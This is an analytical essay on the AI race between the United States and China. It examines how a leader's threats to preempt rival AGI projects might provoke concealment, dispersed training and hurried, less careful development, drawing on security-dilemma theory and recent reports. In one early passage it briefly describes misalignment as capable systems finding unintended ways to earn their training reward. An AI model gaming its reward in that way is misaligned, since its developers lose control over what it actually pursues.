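# How a Leader's Readiness to Preempt Rival AI Projects Can Provoke Them and Shorten Its Own Lead

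## Preemption, leads and the security dilemma

In the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the leader is the project furthest ahead, or the state backing it, and a follower is any rival project trailing it. The lead is the number of months between the leader reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it. A leader's preemptive posture is the words, plans and forces it uses to tell rivals that it may suppress their projects before they catch up. Scholars of international relations have long argued both that threats can work and that they can frighten a rival into more of the behaviour that prompted them.

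The leader worries that a follower will build something dangerous, either as a weapon or by accident. The accident that worries AI researchers most is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers often train systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and that capable systems find unintended ways to earn the reward. The paper cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of these programmes. With so many independent projects, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everybody.

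A lead is also something a careful developer can spend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country comfortably ahead could "cash in" part of its lead on extra alignment work. A leader with eight months in hand could spend three on testing and still be five months ahead, while a leader with two months could not. So a threat to stop the follower looks like protection twice over: it might remove a reckless project, and it might preserve the time the leader needs for its own precautions. (It does nothing about the chance that the leader's own system is the misaligned one.)

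The larger fear behind this is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Some analysts expect AI that improves AI to create such an advantage very quickly, but others doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider a decisive advantage less likely than advocates of racing suggest. But states act on what they expect, so the expectation of such an advantage could be enough to make a leader threaten its rivals and to frighten a follower.

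### Preemptive and preventive action

Strictly, a preemptive strike responds to an attack the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop a future shift in power when no attack is coming and perhaps none is planned. Europe in the summer of 1914 had the incentives for preemption. According to Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), each side believed the first to move could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an advantage the other could never make up. Bismarck once called preventive war suicide from fear of death, though he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

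Most of what AI writers call preemption is prevention in this sense. A leader would attack a follower's project because of what the follower might be able to do in a year or two. A state under a preemptive threat can make itself safer by standing its forces down, but a follower under a preventive threat has no hostile act to call off and can satisfy the leader only if it stops catching up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "preemption" differently, to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, without attacking anyone.

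Followers can also act preventively against leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is close to a decisive strategic advantage. The state knows whether it would use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not. After seeing the leading state's signal, the rival must choose whether to start a preventive conflict before the advantage arrives. A leader that advertises its readiness to suppress other projects is also sending a signal, probably one that makes such a conflict more likely.

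### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each must worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power in what Herz called a "vicious circle".

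In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, whatever it intends. His example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany had good reason to fear it even if Britain wanted only to protect its imports. A leader's capacity to shut down a reckless AI project poses the same problem, because it would work equally well against a careful one.

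Jervis also gives a condition under which coercion fails, and it bears directly on AI. A threat needs to make open conflict the worst outcome for its target. If the target regards some other outcome as worse, it can simply refuse to cooperate, and over time it will become convinced that the threatening state is aggressive. In *Demonstrating Restraint* the rival's worst outcome is for the leading state to use a decisive advantage against its sovereignty. A follower that sees things this way would rather risk conflict than sit still, and on Jervis's reasoning a bare threat will backfire. A follower that regards superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers do, has a different ranking and may well back down. (Unless, of course, the threat itself persuades it that the prize is real.)

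According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage over defence. This includes both whether offsetting a dollar of attacking force takes more or less than a dollar of defensive spending, and whether a state does better by striking first with the forces it already has. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. The combinations of these two variables give four possible worlds.

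| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma persists, but states may find levels of security that are compatible |
| Offensive and defensive postures look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning by what they build | Doubly stable |

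The offence-defence balance for AI is unsettled. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and physical strikes on data centres in the United States or China would be strikes on a nuclear power. Jervis treats secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to a strong defence, since an attacker gains nothing if retaliation then destroys it. This suggests that defence has the advantage against open attack (the right-hand column), though the reasoning applies less clearly to covert sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that developers will use AI to improve their cybersecurity enough to stop attacks reliably, but allows that attacks might improve too. Beliefs about the balance can matter more than the balance itself. In 1914 nearly every general staff thought offence had the advantage, although trench warfare soon proved them wrong.

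Telling offence from defence looks harder still. AI can strengthen a country's cyber defences and also help it break through someone else's. It "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and outsiders' estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. Even plainly protective steps are ambiguous. Jervis counts hardening missile silos as purely defensive, but he also recalls Germany's fortifications in the west in the 1930s, which its foreign minister expected to keep France out while Germany's position in Central Europe changed. A hardened data centre likewise protects whatever its owner is building inside. This evidence puts AI in the top row of the table but doesn't settle which column it belongs in.

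### What each model predicts after a threat

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a course handout that builds on Jervis's earlier work, sets out two accounts of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first state concludes that it was too mild and adds more pressure, and two sides with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the state's mistake is to concede. An ambitious rival takes the concession for weakness, asks for more, and doesn't believe the state's warnings when they finally come.

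If a leader warns that it will not let anyone else reach a certain capability, the spiral model predicts that a follower with modest plans will start to treat advanced AI as a matter of survival. The deterrence model predicts that a follower with large plans will cut them back because they now seem too risky, and that silence from the leader would have emboldened it.

The handout also lists conditions for choosing between the models. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, and more dangerous against one that believes its claims are legitimate. Conceding is riskier when the other state is strong and when its gains are cumulative, so that each one helps it take the next. For China, these conditions point in different directions. Firmness is favoured because China is strong and AI capability is among the most cumulative resources. Yet Rendall and colleagues see little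 public sign that China is racing for superintelligence, and a government that regards its AI industry as ordinary economic development is unlikely to think of itself as an aggressor.

Some spirals come from misperception. Jervis quotes an exchange from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, in which Senator Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Acheson agreed. Anyone who reasons like this will read a rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. A leader that says only reckless AI projects have anything to fear is making the same assumption, and a follower that protests or hides will seem to confirm it. But spirals can also occur without misperception. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, meaning that states that want only security can still drive each other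 into competition. A second set of course notes, from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018), uses "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds and separates them from "tragic" ones, which come from security competition itself. A leader can do a good deal about misperception by explaining itself, but if the follower has already understood it correctly, explanation won't help much, and the leader has to change what it is able or likely to do.

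Jervis points out that sensitivity to spirals can also do harm. British leaders in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War began, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

### Degrees of a preemptive posture

The mildest form of readiness is a capability to preempt that the leader does not disclose. If a follower never learns of the capability, it is neither provoked nor deterred by it. But if the follower suspects that the capability exists, it has to guess at the leader's intentions, and even good intentions are only partly reassuring. Jervis makes this point about the "Schlesinger Doctrine", an American plan of the 1970s for limited nuclear strikes. Even if Moscow trusted the American government of the time not to exploit the new options, it had no guarantee that later governments wouldn't.

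Hints come next, from advisers, executives and former officials whose words a government can disown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of actions that would "slow geopolitical rivals". The phrase doesn't specify the means and need not imply force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, is far more explicit, but it also came from private authors.

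A declared doctrine commits the government itself. It can make a threat clearer and therefore more credible, but it also gives the follower's hardliners a text to quote. Jervis's article includes an older example of such a doctrine. Metternich, who directed Austria's foreign policy after the Napoleonic Wars, accepted that every state was sovereign at home, but argued that great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller ones because a false step in one state could disturb the peace of another. Austria, surrounded by strong powers and exposed to revolutions abroad, found this persuasive, while Britain, safer behind the Channel, rejected it. A government today could make nearly the same argument about a misaligned AI system in another state.

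The most extreme option is a demonstration attack, in which the leader strikes one target to show the others what it will do. Jervis discusses the nuclear version, such as destroying a single isolated base to prove resolve. Such an attack settles most doubts about the leader's will, but rivals remember it for a long time. Bismarck wanted to preserve the status quo after 1871 but struggled to win over other powers because they remembered his earlier wars.

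### The argument as a chain

A preemptive posture could defeat itself, though each step in the argument for this could fail. If followers believe the threat, they may hide, harden and disperse their projects so that an attack would do less damage. They may also speed up to get past the period when they are vulnerable, and take less care over safety because they are working in a hurry and in secret. The leader's margin would then shrink, and its followers' systems would be more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

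A nuclear-armed rival may not believe that another nuclear power would preempt its AI project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless activity. They add, however, that the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage might change this, and that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

Hiding also slows a follower that is trying to hurry. Suppose a project loses a share *c* of its speed by hiding, hardening or dispersing, and gains a proportion *s* from extra money and effort. A follower that needed *W* months at its old pace now needs *W* / ((1 − *c*)(1 + *s*)). If concealment slows it by 20 percent, extra effort has to add more than 25 percent before it arrives any sooner. With 20 months to go and a 50 percent boost, it would finish in about 16.7 months, and a leader whose own pace had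 not changed would lose a little over three months of lead. These figures are invented, but they show that a frightened follower can work much harder and still finish later than it would have at its old pace.

It is also not certain that a threat would make followers hurry. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both sides race however large the catastrophe, because each fears the other will deploy first, even if neither threatens an attack. A preemptive posture adds little speed if followers are already going as fast as they can, but it could add a lot if they aren't, as Rendall and colleagues believe of China. *Against racing to AGI* argues that attacks, or the threat of them, can instead keep advanced developers from rushing ahead.

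*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains the effect on safety through an "alignment tax", the progress a developer gives up when it invests in safety testing. A developer in a hurry is tempted to skip the testing. The paper cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024 over commercial deadlines. Their resignations support the claim that competition erodes care, but they aren't evidence about fear of attack, which might have other effects, such as better security around a dangerous model.

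A follower driven underground might fall further behind and still be more dangerous when it succeeds, because nobody outside has seen its work. The measured gap between the United States and China is also important, because the same loss of time matters more when the lead is short. A leader eight months ahead can lose three months and still have time to test its systems, but the same loss would erase a three-month lead.

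## How rivals read a threat to suppress their projects

A follower can't see whether the leader means to attack it. It has to infer this from speeches, think-tank papers, military contracts and export rules, which often give conflicting evidence. Scholars of international relations call a state's hidden disposition its "type". How far a threat changes the follower's mind depends on what the follower already believed about the leader's type, and on how much more often a leader that would attack makes threats than one that wouldn't.

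### Updating on a threat

Suppose the follower starts by giving a 20 percent chance that the leader is the kind that would attack. It thinks such leaders issue threats 60 percent of the time, and that other leaders do so 20 percent of the time, perhaps to bluff or to please voters at home. Out of 100 imaginary leaders, 20 would attack, and 12 of those make threats. Of the 80 that wouldn't attack, 16 make threats anyway. A follower that hears a threat therefore knows it is facing one of these 28 leaders, 12 of which would attack:

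P(would attack | threat) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43 percent

The follower's estimate has more than doubled, although it still thinks the leader probably wouldn't attack. If the leader makes no threat, the follower lowers its estimate from 20 percent to 11 percent, because only 8 of the 72 leaders that stay silent would attack.

The same threat affects followers differently, depending on how likely they already thought the leader was to attack. A follower that put the chance at 5 percent raises it to 14 percent, and one that put it at 50 percent raises it to 75. But a follower that put it at 90 percent only raises it to 96, because it already expected an attack.

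A change in belief need not change what the follower does. Suppose an attack would set its project back ten months, while hiding the project would cost three months and protect it completely. Hiding is then worthwhile once the chance of an attack passes 30 percent. A follower that moves from 20 percent to 43 will start to hide, while one that moves from 5 to 14 may protest loudly and carry on as before. (All these figures are invented, and real hiding places are less reliable.)

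The example treats the leader's type as fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that it can change, because governments and the aims of the people in them change. The paper calls this the "type shift problem". It also describes a "power shift problem", in which a state's behavior today, while other states can still constrain it, may be a poor guide to how it would behave after advanced AI had removed most of those constraints. Years of friendly statements might therefore reassure a follower less than the example's arithmetic suggests. By the same logic, a threat from today's government should also be weaker evidence of what the state will do later. But the paper argues that adversaries may assume the worst by default, since no official has ever held power on that scale.

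### Whose words count as the state's

The follower also has to decide who speaks for the leader. In the United States, private companies build the most advanced systems, and anyone can publish a plan for stopping China without asking the government.

AlphaGo, which played the board game Go at a superhuman level, came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power. Their reading was understandable. The U.S. Defense Department has since awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the government may form closer ties with such companies in future. The paper notes that even if the ties stay loose, adversaries may believe they are close.

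A follower that counts companies as part of the state has to reconcile what they say with what the government does. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both export-control evasion and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. In the same passage, Anthropic supported engaging with Chinese experts on AI safety.

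Official signals are inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and now lets Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. A suspicious observer in Beijing could treat the slogans as the real policy and attribute the chip sales to commercial greed, while a more trusting one could discount the slogans and treat the chip sales as the real policy.

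How the follower reads a think-tank paper can greatly change how likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose hawkish papers come out of Washington 90 percent of the time if the government would attack and 80 percent of the time if it wouldn't. Such a paper should raise the follower's estimate that the government would attack only from 20 percent to 22. But if the follower thinks officials are using the paper to test reactions, it will treat it like an official threat and raise its estimate to 43 percent. If it also mistakes a newspaper's account of the paper for a second, independent threat, its estimate will reach 69 percent.

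### "Superpowers and AGI" and the Chinese reaction

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in late August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises most of these difficulties. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme and a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it as informed speculation. Without judging whether or when AGI will arrive, he supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and considers what Washington and Beijing might do when both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it and when both do.

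Stokes's passages about strikes concern a world in which China has pulled ahead, perhaps through a "surprise technological breakthrough". Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on the options of a "laggard state", here the United States. The laggard could try to sabotage the leading state's systems, and Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missile and bomb attacks are his "final option". In extracts in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he describes them as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. He allows that such strikes could come before or after China had AGI.

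His formal recommendations are milder. He proposes a scenario exercise on when and how American officials might act against a Chinese AGI project, but he doesn't recommend an attack. He also wants the US government to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

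In the scenario China is ahead, so the United States is not a leader threatening a follower. But China is behind today, and a Chinese official could reasonably read the scenario as a limit on how far China's AI industry may go. The United States may consider bombing Chinese developers if they look likely to overtake, but not while they stay behind. For a country that intends to catch up, that is close to a leader's preemptive posture. The main difference is that the danger arrives later, which leaves more time to prepare.

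The story became blunter as it spread. Stokes had proposed a scenario exercise and declined to predict AGI, but Wilkins wrote that the report called for "readiness drills" and assumed AGI was inevitable, and TechRadar also attributed the claim of inevitability to Stokes. Bombing Chinese data centres was a last resort in the report, but TechRadar's headline presented it as an instruction. On 4 September the portal China.com (2026) ran the story on its military channel under a headline that began "reckless in the extreme". Someone who read only such coverage would probably think an attack was closer to policy than the report suggests.

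The Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's press group, replied the same day. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and emphasized "how close this report sits to official Washington". Kurt Campbell, one of the founders of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and Stokes had worked there too. The newspaper said it was "not unthinkable" that the report's more extreme ideas could become official policy as people moved between think tanks and government.

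People move between CNAS and the government. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), for example, is a CNAS paper on the national security risks of China's advanced AI, and Remler previously led AI policy in a State Department office. But a paper by a former official isn't an announcement of government policy, and CNAS's publications don't all take the same position. In a December 2025 article, CNAS (2025) described military preemption as one extreme of the debate about AGI and recommended humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

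The Global Times also argued, on weaker grounds, that the report had aimed to influence policy from the start. It quoted Stokes as saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and called this a frank admission. The full remark compared AI with nuclear weapons. Stokes meant that policymakers could reason from the nature of AI to its consequences, as an earlier generation had done after learning about the bomb. The newspaper also complained that mainstream American media had mostly ignored the report, and took their silence as indulgence. By this reasoning, even silence is evidence of hostile intent, and Washington could correct the impression only by publicly rejecting a paper it hadn't written.

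These reactions came from the press. A foreign ministry statement would be stronger evidence, because it would commit the government to a position, and a change in what Chinese developers do would be stronger still. Likely signs that the report had changed Chinese behaviour would include fortified data centres, less openness about research, emergency funding or cancelled talks. The Global Times promised that China would "not let this fantasy succeed" but named no step that China would take, and it called for open international cooperation on AI. When it replied, Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance in Washington later that month.

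Still, a few weeks is too short to judge. Data centres take a long time to move, and a government that had decided to hide them would be unlikely to say so. The episode shows how Chinese commentators can interpret an American think-tank paper, but very little about whether such papers change Chinese AI policy. Americans can likewise mistake an angry commentary in the Global Times for Chinese policy, although the newspaper is closer to its government than CNAS is to Washington.

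### Whether China is racing

How much a threat could change also depends on what the follower was already doing. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that AI development doesn't yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Some of its members probably believe what they say, but Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

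The paper says that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public", though public behaviour would be a poor guide to a secret programme. Its footnotes cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Stokes looks at Chinese AI policy in four ways and reaches a more mixed conclusion. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable systems will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China expects adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems to matter more.

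NIPP (2026), an information paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, takes a harder view of Beijing. It traces the technology race to the different ways the United States and China want to organise the world, and says Beijing uses all the tools of state power to give its own companies an advantage. If this is right, the competition didn't start because of American threats and will continue without them.

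Much of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. NIPP could be right about China's ambitions even if nobody in Beijing believed in superintelligence. A government can spend heavily on AI for its factories and armed forces, and want its companies close to the frontier, without thinking that whoever gets to AGI first wins everything. Anthropic's complaints about distillation and smuggled chips are consistent with this. They suggest that Chinese developers badly want to keep up, but training on a leader's outputs, though a cheap way to follow, is unlikely to put them ahead.

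On this evidence, China looks like a serious competitor that doesn't treat reaching superintelligence first as a matter of survival. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, and a proposal to risk war over AGI shows readers that some American strategists think AGI is worth a war. The Global Times, however, treated the CNAS report as a new stage in American efforts to contain Chinese technology, and didn't suggest that China should try to reach AGI sooner.

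### Whether capability frightens rivals by itself

The leader's words may hardly matter. A follower might fear what the leader's AI could do even if Washington's think tanks said nothing. The Chinese reaction to AlphaGo fits this view, since no one had used the program to threaten China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also attribute an all-out race to states' expectation that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals.

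Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument behind MAIM, which starts from the premise that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence. He thinks this premise is about 70 percent likely to be true, because he expects China to become more aware of the danger as AI improves, although its establishment may discount such speculation. In his account, this fear grows as AI advances, even if nobody makes a threat.

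An exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, offers some evidence from the other direction, with Americans reading news about China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants advised the U.S. president in discussions led by a simulated National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

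China makes no threat in this scenario, but its budget and deadline were enough to make some participants recommend countering its progress. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

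Participants also struggled to judge whether the company really had AGI and whether a 12-month timeline was believable. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such a system would bring a durable advantage. Followers would have the same trouble judging a leader's claims, so a boast about a new system could frighten a rival even if the system is much weaker than its makers say.

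The exercise supports the view that capability, or the expectation of it, can alarm a rival without any threat. It can't show how much a threat would add, because every run used the same scenario, in which China threatened nobody. Americans' reactions to a fictional Chinese programme are also weak evidence of how Chinese officials would react to a real American one.

Treating capability and words as rival explanations is also a problem because their effects multiply. The chance of an attack is roughly the chance that the leader will be able to carry one out multiplied by the chance that it would want to. If the follower thinks the leader has only a 10 percent chance of becoming able to attack, a threat that raises its estimate of hostile intent from 20 percent to 43 percent raises the danger from 2 percent to about 4 percent. If it puts that chance at 90 percent, the same threat raises the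 danger from 18 percent to about 39 percent. The leader's words therefore matter more as it becomes more capable, unless the follower has already assumed the worst. A government that was already 90 percent sure of the leader's hostility would fear its capability whatever the leader said.

*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that rivals will probably not be so certain. They may not know whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, or whether it would use one to threaten their survival. A modest change in any of these beliefs could keep a rival from risking a preventive war, but a threat makes rivals more likely to believe that the United States would endanger their survival. A leader can also change its words far more easily than its capability, because it can withdraw a threat, or never make one, without giving up any of its lead.

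## Secrecy, hardening and dispersal

A follower that expects an attack can make its project harder to find, harder to damage or quicker to repair. These protections slow the project and leave the leader knowing less about the follower's progress.

### What each step protects

The easiest step is to stop publishing. A laboratory that keeps its papers and models to itself no longer shows the leader its methods or progress. But it also loses outside users who find faults, outside reviewers of its safety work, and recruits who want to publish. The leader would lose the most information about China, where the leading companies increasingly release their models openly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists this openness as an advantage for American intelligence, which probably has a much harder time infiltrating Chinese laboratories than China has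 infiltrating Western ones.

Vetting, surveillance and limits on foreign travel protect a project against spies and defectors. They also cut the leader off from what it could learn through conference talks, job moves and casual conversation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper against racing to artificial superintelligence, warns that intense surveillance and "air-gapping" (cutting computers off from outside networks) are costly and may put off the best researchers. Such measures can still fail, because spies can bribe, blackmail or persuade people. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite wartime secrecy.

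A leader can't attack a data centre it doesn't know about, so a follower may also hide its sites and chip purchases. The leader can then no longer count the follower's chips and megawatts, which were among the few things it could measure from outside. But a developer that hides its sites can't simply build a huge one wherever electricity is cheapest, and it has to avoid suppliers, lenders and local officials who might talk.

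Hardening protects a site that the leader has already found. Iran, for example, put a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. Thick walls take time to build and conceal little, since a buried data centre still draws power and gives off heat. Network security conceals more, because it blocks spying that might reveal the follower's algorithms to the leader, but it slows researchers down every day. Katzke and Futerman add that heavy security tends to gather a project in one place, where a single attack could do more damage. A follower that spreads its work out has to guard more buildings and trust more people.

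### What it costs to split a training run

The losses from dispersal are easier to estimate than the others, because developers already split training across sites for ordinary reasons. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. After each batch, the sites exchange their computed changes and apply the combined result. Chips waiting for this exchange are idle, so the loss depends on how long the exchange takes compared with the computing.

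*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that spreading a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States would make it at most 5 percent longer. Each batch would take about five seconds to process and each exchange of data between sites about 220 milliseconds, and the estimate assumes that all computing stops during the exchange. The sites would be connected by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable with about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. This network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. These figures are calculated, and the nearest real test Epoch AI mentions is Nvidia's training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

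Less careful designs could lose much more. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), which simulates two data centres up to 1,000 km apart, reports that fibre delays can significantly reduce the useful work processors do. *PowerScale* (2026) looks at a simple arrangement in which every site sends its updates straight to one central point. In this arrangement, adding sites beyond a critical number lowers energy efficiency, though it still speeds up training.

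Chinese researchers have also run real tests. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes an experiment with 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres, in which a new schedule cut the share of idle time by 79 percent. The comparison is with an older schedule under the same limited bandwidth, so it doesn't show how much a single site would have saved. The director of a network that connects computing centres in 40 Chinese cities made a much bolder claim, telling a state newspaper that it achieves 98 percent of a single centre's efficiency, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025). But Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* calls what appears to be the same network experimental, and its early demonstrations mostly tested data transfer.

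The high figure is for training across many small sites with ordinary internet connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that this costs about three times as much as training in one place. The estimate could be well off because it comes from a computer model that extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model to runs with up to 250 times as many.

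The sites in Epoch AI's cheaper design would each draw between 300 and 800 megawatts. A follower that copied this design would be harder to disable with a single attack, but no harder to find. To avoid detection it would need far smaller sites, and Rahman's estimate of a tripled cost applies to those. Dispersal can also make a training run more fragile, since each added link can fail. Newer training methods tolerate some failures, which should reduce this problem.

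A rich developer can treat a tripled cost as a larger bill. One that can't get more chips has to pay in time, because the same chips do only a third of the useful work. Training is also only part of a project. Suppose that it normally takes up half the schedule, and that secrecy either leaves the other half alone or slows it by 20 percent. The concealment cost for the whole project is then:

| | Other work unaffected | Other work 20 percent slower |
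|---|---|---|
| Training takes 5 percent longer | 2 percent | 13 percent |
| Training takes three times as long | 50 percent | 53 percent |

The even split and the 20 percent are invented, but they show why no single figure fits every follower. Restrictions on people could easily set back a follower with a few large sites more than dispersal would. If the follower has many small sites, slow training is by far the largest setback.

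### How hiding feeds suspicion

MAIM's threats of sabotage can work only if each side knows roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. An article in AI Frontiers casts doubt on whether either could know this. Governments can count chips and data centres, but these counts are a poor measure of progress, which may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Research is also spread across many laboratories, some with several sites. Spying could fill some of the gaps, but a state that catches foreign spies in its laboratories can't easily tell whether they came to monitor its progress or to steal its work.

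The United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when the chips were for a national cloud service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design altogether. A leader that expects to lose everything if it misses a real breakthrough will probably tolerate many false alarms.

Hiding makes both mistakes more likely. Suppose the leader thinks a follower is about 18 months from a dangerous capability, with a normally distributed uncertainty whose standard deviation is 3 months. The leader will then see about a 2 percent chance that the follower gets there within a year. If the follower hides its work and the standard deviation grows to 9 months, that chance rises to about 25 percent, although the follower is no closer. Even if hiding delays the project by four months, and the leader knows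 this, the chance is still about 13 percent. A leader that would act at 10 percent now has a reason to do so, which gives a follower that understands this a reason to hide more.

The process may settle down. If every 10-point rise in the leader's estimate leads to hiding that adds another 5 points, an initial 10-point rise levels off at 20. If the hiding adds 10 or more, the estimate keeps rising until the follower runs out of things to hide or the leader acts. Very good concealment may protect the follower even while it alarms the leader, because a leader that has lost track of the follower's sites has more reason to strike but less ability to. Partial concealment is probably the most dangerous, because it frightens the leader and leaves some targets in view while suggesting that they won't stay in view for long.

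Followers may also be tempted to spread false information that makes them look further behind than they are. AI Frontiers describes this as rational for China but destabilising, especially if the United States found out. The leader would then have little reason to believe even honest reports of slow progress.

### Transparency and security

A follower could instead try to reassure the leader by letting it inspect the follower's project. Katzke and Futerman discuss Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why arms control is rare, the "transparency-security tradeoff". Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that the state becomes less safe. Vaynman and Volpe later added that the tradeoff is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors need to see more, and for those that a state uses throughout its economy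 and armed forces, because inspectors are more likely to see something sensitive.

AI in general has both problems. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence has neither, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see anyway, and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. States could protect other secrets by keeping this training off the computers that run their military AI. Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspection need not be perfect, because if both sides would much rather avoid a race, each can hold back as long as it thinks the other probably will too.

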